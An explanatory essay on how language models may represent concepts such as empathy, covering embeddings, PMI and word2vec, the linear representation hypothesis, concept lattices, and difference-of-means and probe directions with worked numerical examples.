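# How language models represent concepts such as empathy, and whether they need definitions to learn them

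## What it means for a language model to represent a concept

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and since 2013 researchers have found that some concepts, such as gender, sentiment and particular emotions, correspond to regular patterns in those numbers. Empathy is a harder case because the word covers something people infer, feel and act on, and because psychologists disagree about what it means.

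In what form, if any, does a language model hold a concept such as empathy? Does that form depend on training text that explicitly defines empathy, or would ordinary uses of the word and stories about people produce it anyway?

### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model given the unfinished sentence "Maria saw the little boy crying and felt" first splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up its vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, so this sentence has eight, but a rarer word such as "empathizing" may be split into two or three. Each token in the vocabulary has a number that identifies its row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model uses in place of the token. The model learns the table's entries during training, along with its other parameters, as *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws,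 and Economics* (2025) explains.

At this point "crying" has the same vector that it has in every other sentence. The layers change that. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the process in terms that later work has taken over. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "felt" can take in what earlier layers computed at "boy" and "crying". A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as an equation, which in simplified notation is

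h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention(l) + feedforward(l)

where h(l) is the stream at one position after layer l. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

Attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "crying" cannot reflect "felt". Only the last position can draw on the whole sentence, so the model uses the final vector there to predict the next token. It rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This step, called unembedding, gives every token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only "sad", "sorry" and "hungry", with scores of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities would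 be about 71, 26 and 4 per cent. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### Weights and activations

The model's weights are the numbers in its embedding table and in the matrices inside its layers. At each position in a very large body of text, training compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After training, the weights stay the same for every input.

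Activations are the vectors the model computes with those weights for one particular input. They differ by sentence, by position and by layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the research model Gaperon has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Counting only the states of the stream after each layer, the eight tokens about Maria produce just over a million numbers.

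A model with fixed weights can produce very different activations for the same word in different contexts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists cases where this matters, such as "bad" in the reply "Not too bad actually", or "bank", which has several meanings. Static word embeddings, an older technique, cannot separate these uses because they assign each word one vector whatever the context. Earlier sentences can also change a word's activations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message about a ten-year marriage. The versions differed in whether the couple's life had lately been really hard or really good, but both continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. The researchers computed a happiness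 score from the activations on that sentence. The score hardly differed between the versions in the early layers, but differed substantially in the late layers.

Finding the concept of empathy in a model means finding a pattern of activations that goes with empathy. No entry in the weights has that label, so researchers run texts through the model and compare the resulting activations. The weights produced the pattern, so it is evidence of what training left in them, but the evidence is indirect and depends on which texts the researchers chose.

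### Directions, clusters and angles

Researchers most often look for a pattern called a direction. This is a vector in the space of activations, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. For a simple example in two dimensions, let the direction for empathy be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along d. To calculate it, we multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add the results. For the activation (4, 3), this gives 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, here 5 and 1, which gives 0.96. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). The activations below are invented.

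| Sentence | Activation | Dot product with d | Cosine similarity with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| She held his hand while he wept. | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| She wept with him all night. | (8, 6) | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| She tightened the last bolt. | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| She laughed while he wept. | (−4, −3) | −4.8 | −0.96 |

The second activation is twice as long as the first. Its dot product doubles and its cosine similarity stays the same.

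A cluster is a group of vectors that are closer to one another than to the rest, so it depends on how closeness is measured. In the example, the vectors for the first two sentences point in the same direction but are 5 units apart, almost as far as the first is from the sentence about the bolt, at 6 units. It also matters what each vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues computed one vector for each of 171 emotion words and compared them by cosine similarity. Fear was close to anxiety, while joy and sadness had a negative similarity. These results show that the vectors for related concepts cluster, but not whether the activations for individual sentences form clear groups.

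One reason to look at directions rather than single entries of the list is that the entries depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that connects to it, would leave the model's predictions exactly the same. Two models from separate training runs share no axes, so a direction found in one model applies only to that model. Directions also matter at the output, where the score of each token is the dot product of the final, rescaled activation with that token's row of the unembedding matrix.

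The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models encode concepts in this way. In the formal version given by *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), an activation h that encodes the concepts C₁ to Cₙ is the sum h = c₁ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, for which a network's activation might extend along the directions for "peak", "pyramid", "symmetry" and "tallness" all at once. The formula resembles the equation for the residual stream, which is a sum of layer outputs because engineers built it that way. Whether the stream is also a sum of concept vectors is an empirical question.

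*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) documents mixed evidence for the hypothesis that language models represent features as directions. The best-known support comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the same step separated male from female in both pairs. But GloVe, a set of static embeddings, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test of this kind and less than 30 per cent in a larger one. The strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and some arrange numbers in a spiral. The weak form, that some features are directions, is supported by many examples but is so loose that almost no result could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude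 that a claim that a feature is a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. For example, one study they review tested gender on noun pairs such as king and queen, and another tested it on sentences about what a nurse said. Success with the nouns would not guarantee success with the sentences. A claim about an "empathy direction" needs the same details before anyone can check it.

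Even a well-specified direction might fall short of being a concept. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) acknowledges that philosophers and cognitive scientists have no agreed standard for what a concept is. It turns criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor into four tests: (1) the system must apply its labels to the right things; (2) the same internal marker must appear in every instance of a concept; (3) deleting one concept must leave the others intact; and (4) deleting a concept must damage the predictions that depend on it. The networks tested, which classified images of simple shapes, passed the first three, but the result on the fourth, causal test remained open. The fourth test is the hard one for language models too. A usable concept is an internal representation that applies to new cases and changes what the model does, and a pattern can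 do the first without the second. Researchers check the first with a probe, a simple classifier that works on activations, and the second by steering, adding a direction to the activations while the model writes.

### What "empathy" names

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word "empathy" into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". It has been hard to define ever since. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, collected forty-three definitions and sorted the disagreements between them under eight headings, including whether the observer's emotion must match the other person's and whether empathy must lead to any behaviour.

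Their most discussed heading is the division of empathy into a cognitive and an affective part. Cognitive empathy is the ability to understand what another person feels. Affective empathy is an emotional response to that feeling, which *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations*, a 2026 review, describes as sharing the feeling while staying aware that it belongs to someone else. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* illustrates cognitive empathy alone with a person who sees a stranger in tears and concludes that the stranger is sad, without feeling sad or caring. Cuff and colleagues cite research in which people with autism often showed weaker cognitive empathy and average affective empathy, while psychopathic individuals often showed the reverse. They add that the two parts normally interact.

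Empathy is also closely related to emotional contagion, sympathy and personal distress. In emotional contagion, a person catches a mood from others without noticing where it came from. Sympathy is concern for someone, and need not involve feeling what they feel. Personal distress is a self-focused upset at someone else's trouble. These differences matter for experiments on language models, because an experimenter who collects "empathic" texts that mostly express concern will find a direction for sympathy and may well call it empathy.

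A model can represent the concept of empathy without having empathy, just as a historian can represent the concept of chivalry without being chivalrous. A model represents the concept if its activations distinguish cases of empathy from other cases and it uses that distinction to produce its output. Sofroniew and colleagues state that the emotion representations they found do not imply any subjective experience, and they expect models to have learned representations of hunger and fatigue from human text too. The difference between representing empathy and having it is slightly less clear for cognitive empathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that merely inferring someone's sadness from knowledge of a diagnosis would count as cognitive empathy, and suggests that the term may therefore be misleading. By that definition, a model that correctly classifies a message as sad has already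 shown some cognitive empathy, though it could do so by representing sadness without representing empathy.

### Two accounts of how a model gets a concept

*From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) describes two rival explanations of how a language model learns a concept. On the definitional hypothesis, the model learns it from text that states it outright, such as a handbook explaining that eagles and owls are raptors. On the distributional hypothesis, the model learns it from the contexts in which words occur. "Eagle" and "owl" both appear near "fly" and "hunt", so the model treats them as similar, whether or not "raptor" ever appears. This hypothesis rests on an older idea, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which Braun credits to the linguist Zellig Harris (1954).

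"Empathy is the capacity to understand and share another person's feelings" is an explicit definition. "She answered the complaint with real empathy" uses the word without explaining it, and "He had buried a parent himself, so he let her talk" describes a case of empathy without using the word. The definitional hypothesis is that a model learns the concept mainly from sentences like the first, while the distributional hypothesis is that sentences like the other two are enough.

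Xiong and Staab favour the distributional account for two reasons. Definitions are uncommon outside encyclopedias and handbooks, and a definition needs a name to define, which some concepts lack. For example, English has no popular word for birds that both swim and hunt, but their shared attributes still identify the group. Xiong and Staab's experiments support the distributional account, but they used masked language models, which fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it, so the result may not carry over to models that predict the next token. The first reason is also weaker than it seems, because the training text of a large model includes encyclopedias and handbooks, and definitions can make up a small share of that text and still occur many times.

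A purely definitional account has trouble with empathy, because a model would have had to learn the concept from dozens of conflicting definitions. The two accounts also overlap, because a definition is itself a context. The one above places "empathy" near "understand", "share" and "feelings", and a model could learn from those words without treating the sentence as a definition. Definitions and ordinary usage could each produce a direction in the model's activations, so finding such a direction does not show which kind of text produced it. Researchers would have to change the training data to find out.

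## How next-token training turns word use into coefficients over tokens

If a model can learn the concept of empathy from ordinary use of the word, training must convert that use into numbers. In the strongest form of the distributional account, these numbers are a list of coefficients, one for each token in the vocabulary. The coefficient is positive for tokens that become more likely when the concept is present, such as "listened" or "comforted", and negative for tokens that become less likely, such as "invoice". On this view, the trained weights don't need to contain anything else about empathy, and a definition affects the coefficients only as one more sentence containing the word. Something close to this has been proved mathematically for an older and simpler kind of model.

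### Counting which words occur together

The theorem concerns pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would produce. For a word w and a nearby context word c, it is

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

where P(w, c) is the share of all word–context pairs in a text that consist of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each of them. If the two words occurred independently, the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. Suppose an invented text contains 200 pairs, with these counts.

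| | listened | comforted | paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empathy | 30 | 18 | 2 | 50 |
| sympathy | 18 | 30 | 2 | 50 |
| invoice | 2 | 2 | 96 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

"Empathy" and "listened" each occur in 50 of the 200 pairs. If they occurred independently, we would expect to find them together in 50 × 50 / 200 = 12.5 pairs. They occur together in 30 pairs, which is 2.4 times as many, and the natural logarithm of 2.4 is 0.88.

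Suppose we delete every sentence that defines empathy, and that this removes a fifth of all the pairs with "empathy", including 8 of the 30 with "listened" and 2 of the 18 with "comforted". The next table gives the PMI before and after the deletion.

| | listened | comforted | paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| empathy | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.36 → 0.46 | −2.53 → −2.35 |
| sympathy | 0.36 → 0.49 | 0.88 → 0.86 | −2.53 → −2.58 |
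| invoice | −2.53 → −2.40 | −2.53 → −2.54 | 0.65 → 0.60 |

The deletion changes very little. The value for "empathy" and "listened" rises slightly because the totals also shrink, so the words would now appear together only 8.8 times by chance. If we treat each row as its word's vector, the cosine similarity between "empathy" and "sympathy" rises from 0.96 to 0.97, and the similarity between "empathy" and "invoice" falls from −0.49 to −0.52.

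This stability depends on how much of the evidence the definitions supplied. If they had supplied 28 of the 30 pairs with "listened" and no other pairs, removing them would have lowered the PMI with "listened" from 0.88 to −0.34. The distributional account therefore predicts that removing definitions will have little effect on the associations of a word with many ordinary uses, but may substantially change those of a word that occurs mainly in glossaries.

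### From counts to word vectors

The program word2vec learns static word embeddings without building a table of counts. In its best-known version, every word has one vector as a word and another as context. When a word appears near a context word in the text, training raises the dot product of the first word's word vector and the second's context vector. For each such pair, it also draws k context words at random and lowers the dot product of the first word's word vector with each of their context vectors.

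Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure converges to. Let x be the dot product for "empathy" and "listened", and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. With the counts from the first table and k = 1, training maximises

30 × log σ(x) + 12.5 × log σ(−x)

The first term comes from the 30 times the pair occurs in the text and pulls x up, while the second comes from the 12.5 times the pair would occur among random draws and pulls x down. The two balance when 30 × σ(−x) = 12.5 × σ(x). Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals e^x, e^x = 30 / 12.5 = 2.4, and x is 0.88, which equals the PMI. For other values of k, the best dot product is PMI − log k. Word2vec therefore implicitly factorises the PMI table into two smaller matrices, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose product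 reproduces the table up to a constant.

The proof assumes that each dot product can vary independently of the others. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that this requires at least as many dimensions as words, though later work weakened the condition. Practical embeddings have far fewer dimensions. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on the English Wikipedia, with 1.5 billion tokens and a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 1, 100-dimensional vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31 per cent, and 1,000-dimensional vectors missed it by 7 per cent. Errors on rare pairs affect the objective less, because each pair is weighted by its frequency, so a compressed model reproduces common associations best.

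Another gap is that word pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. A common fix is to replace all negative entries with 0. Levy and Goldberg subtracted log k from the PMI values, made this replacement, and used the table's rows directly as word vectors. These vectors beat word2vec on two word-similarity tasks and on one of two analogy tasks. Counts of neighbouring words therefore seem to be enough for judging similarity between single words, whatever kind of sentence the neighbours came from.

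### Coefficients in a transformer

A transformer's last step has the same form as word2vec, although a transformer does not factorise a table of word pairs. This step gives each token y the score h · u(y), where h is the final activation and u(y) is the token's output vector, its row of the unembedding matrix. The activation h replaces word2vec's context vector, and the model computes it from all the preceding text.

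Adding a × d to h, where d is a direction and a is a number, changes the score of every token y by a × (d · u(y)). The number d · u(y) is the direction's coefficient on that token. Meta's LLaMA-2 models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so any direction at their output has about 32,000 coefficients, one per token. Because a vocabulary usually has several times more tokens than an activation has entries, the full list of coefficients normally determines the direction, so a concept at the final layer can be described by its coefficients without losing information.

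A direction's coefficients are evidence that it represents something only if they form a recognisable pattern, which training has to produce. The same algebra gives coefficients to any direction, including a random one.

### One step of training

Training reduces cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) describes the standard setup, in which the output vectors are trainable. In a step of plain gradient descent, the output vector of the token that came next moves by η × (1 − p) × h, and the output vector of every other token moves by −η × p × h, where p is the probability the model gave to the token whose vector is moving and η is a small step size.

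The earlier example had a three-word vocabulary of "sad", "sorry" and "hungry", with scores of 3, 2 and 0. Suppose the final activation is h = (2, 1), η is 0.1, and the next word in the text was "sorry".

| Token | Output vector before | Probability before | Output vector after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sad | (1, 1) | 71% | (0.86, 0.93) | 55% |
| sorry | (1, 0) | 26% | (1.15, 0.07) | 41% |
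| hungry | (−1, 2) | 4% | (−1.01, 2.00) | 4% |

The vector for "sorry" has moved towards the activation, and the vector for "sad" has moved away from it by almost as much. The vector for "hungry" has hardly moved, because the model gave that word so little probability that there was little to correct.

Training also uses the same error to change the weights in the earlier layers, which produce h. "Sorry" becomes more likely when h shifts in the direction of the output vector for "sorry" minus the average of all three output vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Here that difference is (0.07, −0.78), so the shift mostly lowers the second entry of h, which favoured "sad" over "sorry".

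Under plain gradient descent, a token's output vector after many steps is its starting value plus a weighted sum of activations. The sum adds activations from places where the token came next and subtracts those from places where the model gave it probability but another token came next. Tokens that follow similar contexts therefore receive similar additions. The algorithms used for large models adjust the step sizes in more complex ways but follow the same basic pattern. Training treats a definition the same way as a line of dialogue, with one prediction to correct per token.

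### What the coefficients of an emotion look like

Sofroniew and colleagues calculated such coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using emotion vectors they made by averaging the model's activations over short stories. For each of twelve vectors, they published the five tokens it raised most and the five it lowered most. Four of the twelve are shown here.

| Emotion vector | Tokens raised most | Tokens lowered most |
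|---|---|---|
| Desperate | desperate, desper, urgent, bankrupt, urg | pleased, amusing, enjoying, anno, enjoyed |
| Afraid | panic, trem, terror, paran, Terror | enthusi, enthusiasm, anno, enjoyed, advent |
| Guilty | guilt, conscience, guilty, shame, blamed | interrupted, ecc, calm, surprisingly, sur |
| Loving | treas, loved, ♥, treasure, loving | supposedly, presumably, passive, allegedly, fric |

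Many entries are forms or fragments of the emotion word. "Bankrupt" is more informative because it is not a synonym of "desperate", and a dictionary would probably not use it in the definition. It names a situation in which people become desperate, the sort of association a model would learn from ordinary use. But the model also wrote the stories used to derive the vectors, and if many of its desperate characters had money troubles, "bankrupt" could reflect the plots as much as the concept.

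The lowered tokens are harder to interpret. It makes sense that the "desperate" vector lowers "pleased", but there is no obvious reason for "guilty" to lower "interrupted" or the fragment "ecc". Five tokens taken from each end of a very long list will include some that are there by chance. Also, none of the twelve vectors is for empathy.

### Hierarchies of concepts from probabilities

A list of associated tokens does not by itself explain how a model could represent that an eagle is a kind of bird, or that empathy is a kind of response to another person. Xiong and Staab tried to recover such relations from token probabilities using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of which objects have which attributes. A formal concept is a set of objects paired with all the attributes they share, where no other object has all of those attributes.

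Suppose eagles and owls fly and hunt, sparrows only fly, and penguins hunt and swim. Eagles, owls and sparrows, paired with the attribute "fly", form one concept. Eagles and owls, paired with the attributes "fly" and "hunt", form another, which lies below the first because it has fewer objects and more attributes. Ordering all the concepts this way gives a lattice, a hierarchy in which any two concepts have a closest shared parent and a closest shared child.

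To fill in the table, Xiong and Staab gave the masked model BERT sentence patterns such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". They filled one blank with an object or an attribute and recorded the probability of each candidate for the other. They then combined three differently worded patterns, rescaled the log probabilities, and applied a cut-off to decide whether each object had each attribute.

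The method worked much better on some subjects than others. The basic BERT model ranked a correct answer first in 75 per cent of cases for the official languages of regions, compared with 25 per cent for a method that measured the distance between the words' final-layer vectors. For the behaviour of animals, it did so in only 8 per cent of cases, though a correct answer was among the first ten about half the time. BERT failed almost completely on diseases and their symptoms, but BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical text, reached an F1 score of 0.61 (F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). The language lattice also contained a group that nobody had specified in advance, the regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium.

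Xiong and Staab attribute the differences to how often the training text mentioned the facts, and the contrast between BERT and BioBERT supports this explanation. They also prove that, if every sentence pairs an object with an attribute it really has, simple counting recovers the whole table as the number of sentences grows. But these results are weak evidence that models can do without definitions. "The official language of Austria is German" states a fact as a reference book would, and BERT's training text included Wikipedia. The experiment doesn't separate what the model learned from such statements from what it learned from passing mentions. Empathy would be harder still, because people rarely list its attributes in sentences of this form.

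*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) extends this idea to models that predict the next token and combines it with the idea of directions. Each attribute becomes a direction with a threshold, which separates activations that have the attribute from those that don't. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Xiong tested this on three families of openly available models, LLaMA 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, using words from WordNet, a database that organizes English words into categories and subcategories.

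For animals, the directions predicted which words had which attributes with F1 scores of 82 to 83 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for random directions. For the abstract domains of events and cognition, the scores were 70 to 75 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for random directions. In LLaMA, predictions of which concepts contained which others reached 77 per cent for animals and 68 to 70 per cent for the abstract domains. Larger LLaMA models improved most on the abstract words. GPT-4o drew up the attributes and decided which words had them, so these scores partly measure agreement between language models. Because empathy is abstract, the lower scores on abstract words are probably the better guide to it.

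### The formal version of the hypothesis

Xiong's thresholds presuppose that an attribute is a direction. Researchers have used that claim in three senses, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It can mean that the differences within word pairs, such as "king" and "queen", are parallel, that a linear probe can read the concept from an activation, or that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

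They then show how these are related. For them a concept is anything that can vary on its own, and pairs of outputs that differ only in that respect define it. The concept of male versus female has a linear representation at the output if u("queen") − u("king"), u("woman") − u("man") and all similar differences point in one direction d. The link to probing follows almost immediately. When one softmax probability is divided by another, the totals cancel, so

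log [ P("queen") / P("king") ] = h · (u("queen") − u("king")) = α × (h · d)

for some positive number α. The dot product of an activation with d therefore determines the odds of "queen" over "king", which is what a linear probe tries to estimate.

For interventions, Park and colleagues compare contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", instead of output words. If the differences between such contexts share a direction, adding it to an activation raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but doesn't change the odds of "king" over its French equivalent "roi", since language and gender can vary independently. They found linear representations of a variety of concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

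Their results also raise a problem with comparing directions by the angle between them. The probabilities depend only on dot products between activations and output vectors. For example, the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and the activation (2, 3) gives them scores of 2 and 3. If the second output vector becomes (1, 1) and the activation becomes (2, 1), the scores are still 2 and 3, but the cosine similarity of the output vectors rises from 0 to 0.71. If all the output vectors are transformed in this way, and all the activations are transformed to compensate, every prediction stays the same, so the two versions have the same training loss.

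Park and colleagues respond by choosing a different dot product that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. They estimate it from the covariance of the output vectors, a matrix that records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary, but others might choose a different one. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Parallel differences are more reliable than angles, because parallel vectors stay parallel under a transformation like the one above. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them.

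It is uncertain how much of this applies to empathy, because the definition relies on pairs that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen", and "empathy" has no such partner. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. It represents each concept by a vector and a set of categories by a polytope, a many-cornered shape such as a triangle. Tests on more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 agreed with the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the right angles and polytopes also appear where they should not. The objection is serious because two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles.

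Neat word pairs do not guarantee success either. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the activations that carries a grammatical concept, judging candidates by the model's own next-word probabilities. A single dimension was enough to control whether two models wrote a singular or a plural verb. The same method did not give control over grammatical gender in French, although French adjectives come in masculine and feminine pairs. Failures like this one are easy to overlook because, as Lee and colleagues found, in a substantial share of published work researchers assume the linear hypothesis to justify their tools without testing it.

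### Why training might favour parallel differences

The softmax formula does not require u("queen") − u("king") to be parallel to u("woman") − u("man"). *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers one explanation of why they might be. It treats text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts that influence both the context and the next token. In this simplified setting, linear structure results from the softmax objective together with the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to reach some solutions and not others when many fit the data equally well.

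The gradient step above suggests how this could happen. Output vectors move only along activations. In contexts about a woman, "queen" is more likely than "king", and "woman" is more likely than "man". If the activations for those contexts share a component, training will move the output vector for "queen" away from the one for "king" along that component, and the vector for "woman" away from the one for "man". Training doesn't separate the pairs as consistently in other directions, so the shared direction can come to dominate both differences.

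Some predictions of this account agreed with measurements on LLaMA-2. *Beyond the Black Box* also reports that in saved intermediate versions of a model, concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pretraining, the main phase of next-token training. The account explains how a concept could become a direction if text varied as though the concept were a hidden yes-or-no variable. That is a crude model of empathy, which comes in degrees and has parts that can occur without each other.

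### Where coefficients over tokens fall short

A PMI table has one entry for each pair of words, but a message's meaning can change even when almost all of its words stay the same. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied X from safe to dangerous doses. Just before the model's reply, how far the activation extended along each emotion vector changed with the dose. The vectors' coefficients on the vocabulary stayed the same because they depend only on fixed quantities.

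A larger table, with whole messages as its contexts, would not solve the problem because most long messages occur once or never, and the table would have no counts for a new message. The model has to compute the concept's activation for that message from what it learned from other text. Coefficients describe how an active concept affects the output, but having a concept also requires recognizing when it applies, which is harder and depends on earlier layers.

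The list of tokens is also least reliable in those layers. The logit lens multiplies a middle-layer vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers would pass the vector on unchanged. The emotion vectors in the table came from about two-thirds of the way through the model, so the coefficients measure only the vectors' direct effect on the output.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a correction to the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation alters the final-layer activations at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, then applied the unembedding matrix. This gives every token its own direction at each layer, which represents the model's readiness to produce that token, either next or later. In the last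 few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses agreed closely. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens recovered readable content where the logit lens failed, although it too produced mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

The researchers used this tool to measure how much of a concept's representation consists of token directions. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector with a combination of 16 token directions. They kept the number small because there are more token directions than dimensions, so an unrestricted combination could reproduce any vector. The combination accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

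That small part had most of the influence on the model's output. In one experiment, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers replaced the representation of that item with that of another. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped only the token parts, and in 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainder, adjusted to the same size. So the strong view is right about the part of a concept that the model can put into words, but explains little about the other nine-tenths of the vector. The measurement covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes a phrase such as "fellow feeling".

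A further experiment shows that a model can use a property without its name appearing among the tokens in the Jacobian lens. The model read a passage that called for an adjective next and answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens as it read. When the researchers put a question about the part of speech before the same passage, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model used the property both times, but its name appeared only when the task required naming it. A model might likewise recognise that a grieving user needs a listener and answer accordingly, without "empathy" appearing near the top of the lens's list of tokens.

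## How a concept direction is found and tested

A model can use a property even when the property's name isn't among the tokens it favours, so researchers usually look for a concept by starting with texts that show it. They compare the model's activations on those texts with its activations on texts that lack the concept, and treat the difference as a candidate direction. They then test that direction on new texts and by using it to steer the model.

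### Subtracting the averages

The simplest method is called difference of means. Researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible, such as empathic and neutral replies to the same messages. They run each text through the model, record the activation at one layer and one token, average each set and subtract:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋

Here h₊ stands for the activations on the n₊ texts with the concept, and h₋ for those on the n₋ texts without it. Suppose a model's activations have two entries. An empathic reply adds (2, 0) to the activation, and a long reply adds (4, 4).

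| Reply | Activation h | h · (1, 0) | h · (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, short | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral, long | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Empathic, short | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Empathic, long | (6, 4) | 6 | 2 |

The empathic replies average (4, 2) and the neutral ones (2, 2), so v = (2, 0). Length cancels because each set contains one long reply. If the researchers used only the long empathic reply and the short neutral one, they would get v = (6, 4) and label it empathy, even though it is closer to the direction for length (cosine similarity 0.98) than to the direction for empathy (0.83).

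The choice of token and layer also matters. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements in LLaMA-2 models, used activations from the closing punctuation mark. At the last word, the main pattern sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a group whether or not they were true. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tried every layer on a set-aside tenth of their data and chose layer 13 for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and layer 21 for a larger Qwen model.

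### Training a probe

A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. The usual kind, logistic regression, gives each activation h a probability σ(w · h + b) of showing the concept, where σ is the same function as in word2vec. Training adjusts the probe's direction, w, and the number b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

For the four replies, w points along (1, −1), at 45 degrees to v. It differs from v because, as the table shows, the long neutral reply scores higher than the short empathic one along (1, 0), the direction of v. Along (1, −1), length has no effect on the score, and the probe separates the empathic replies from the neutral ones perfectly. The two methods can disagree when the texts also vary in some other way whose direction is not at right angles to the concept's. If the activations within each set vary equally in all directions, the methods agree.

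A direction that is better for detecting a concept can be worse for changing it. Adding v to the activation of the short neutral reply gives (2, 0), the activation of the short empathic reply. Adding (1, −1) instead makes the reply just as empathic but also subtracts a quarter of the length vector, because (1, −1) = (2, 0) − ¼ × (4, 4).

*The Geometry of Truth* reports a similar gap. The researchers derived both kinds of direction from statements about cities and added them to activations on false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two directions classified the statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58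 and 0.55. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, replicates a related difference-of-means result, with a score of 0.88 against the original 0.85.

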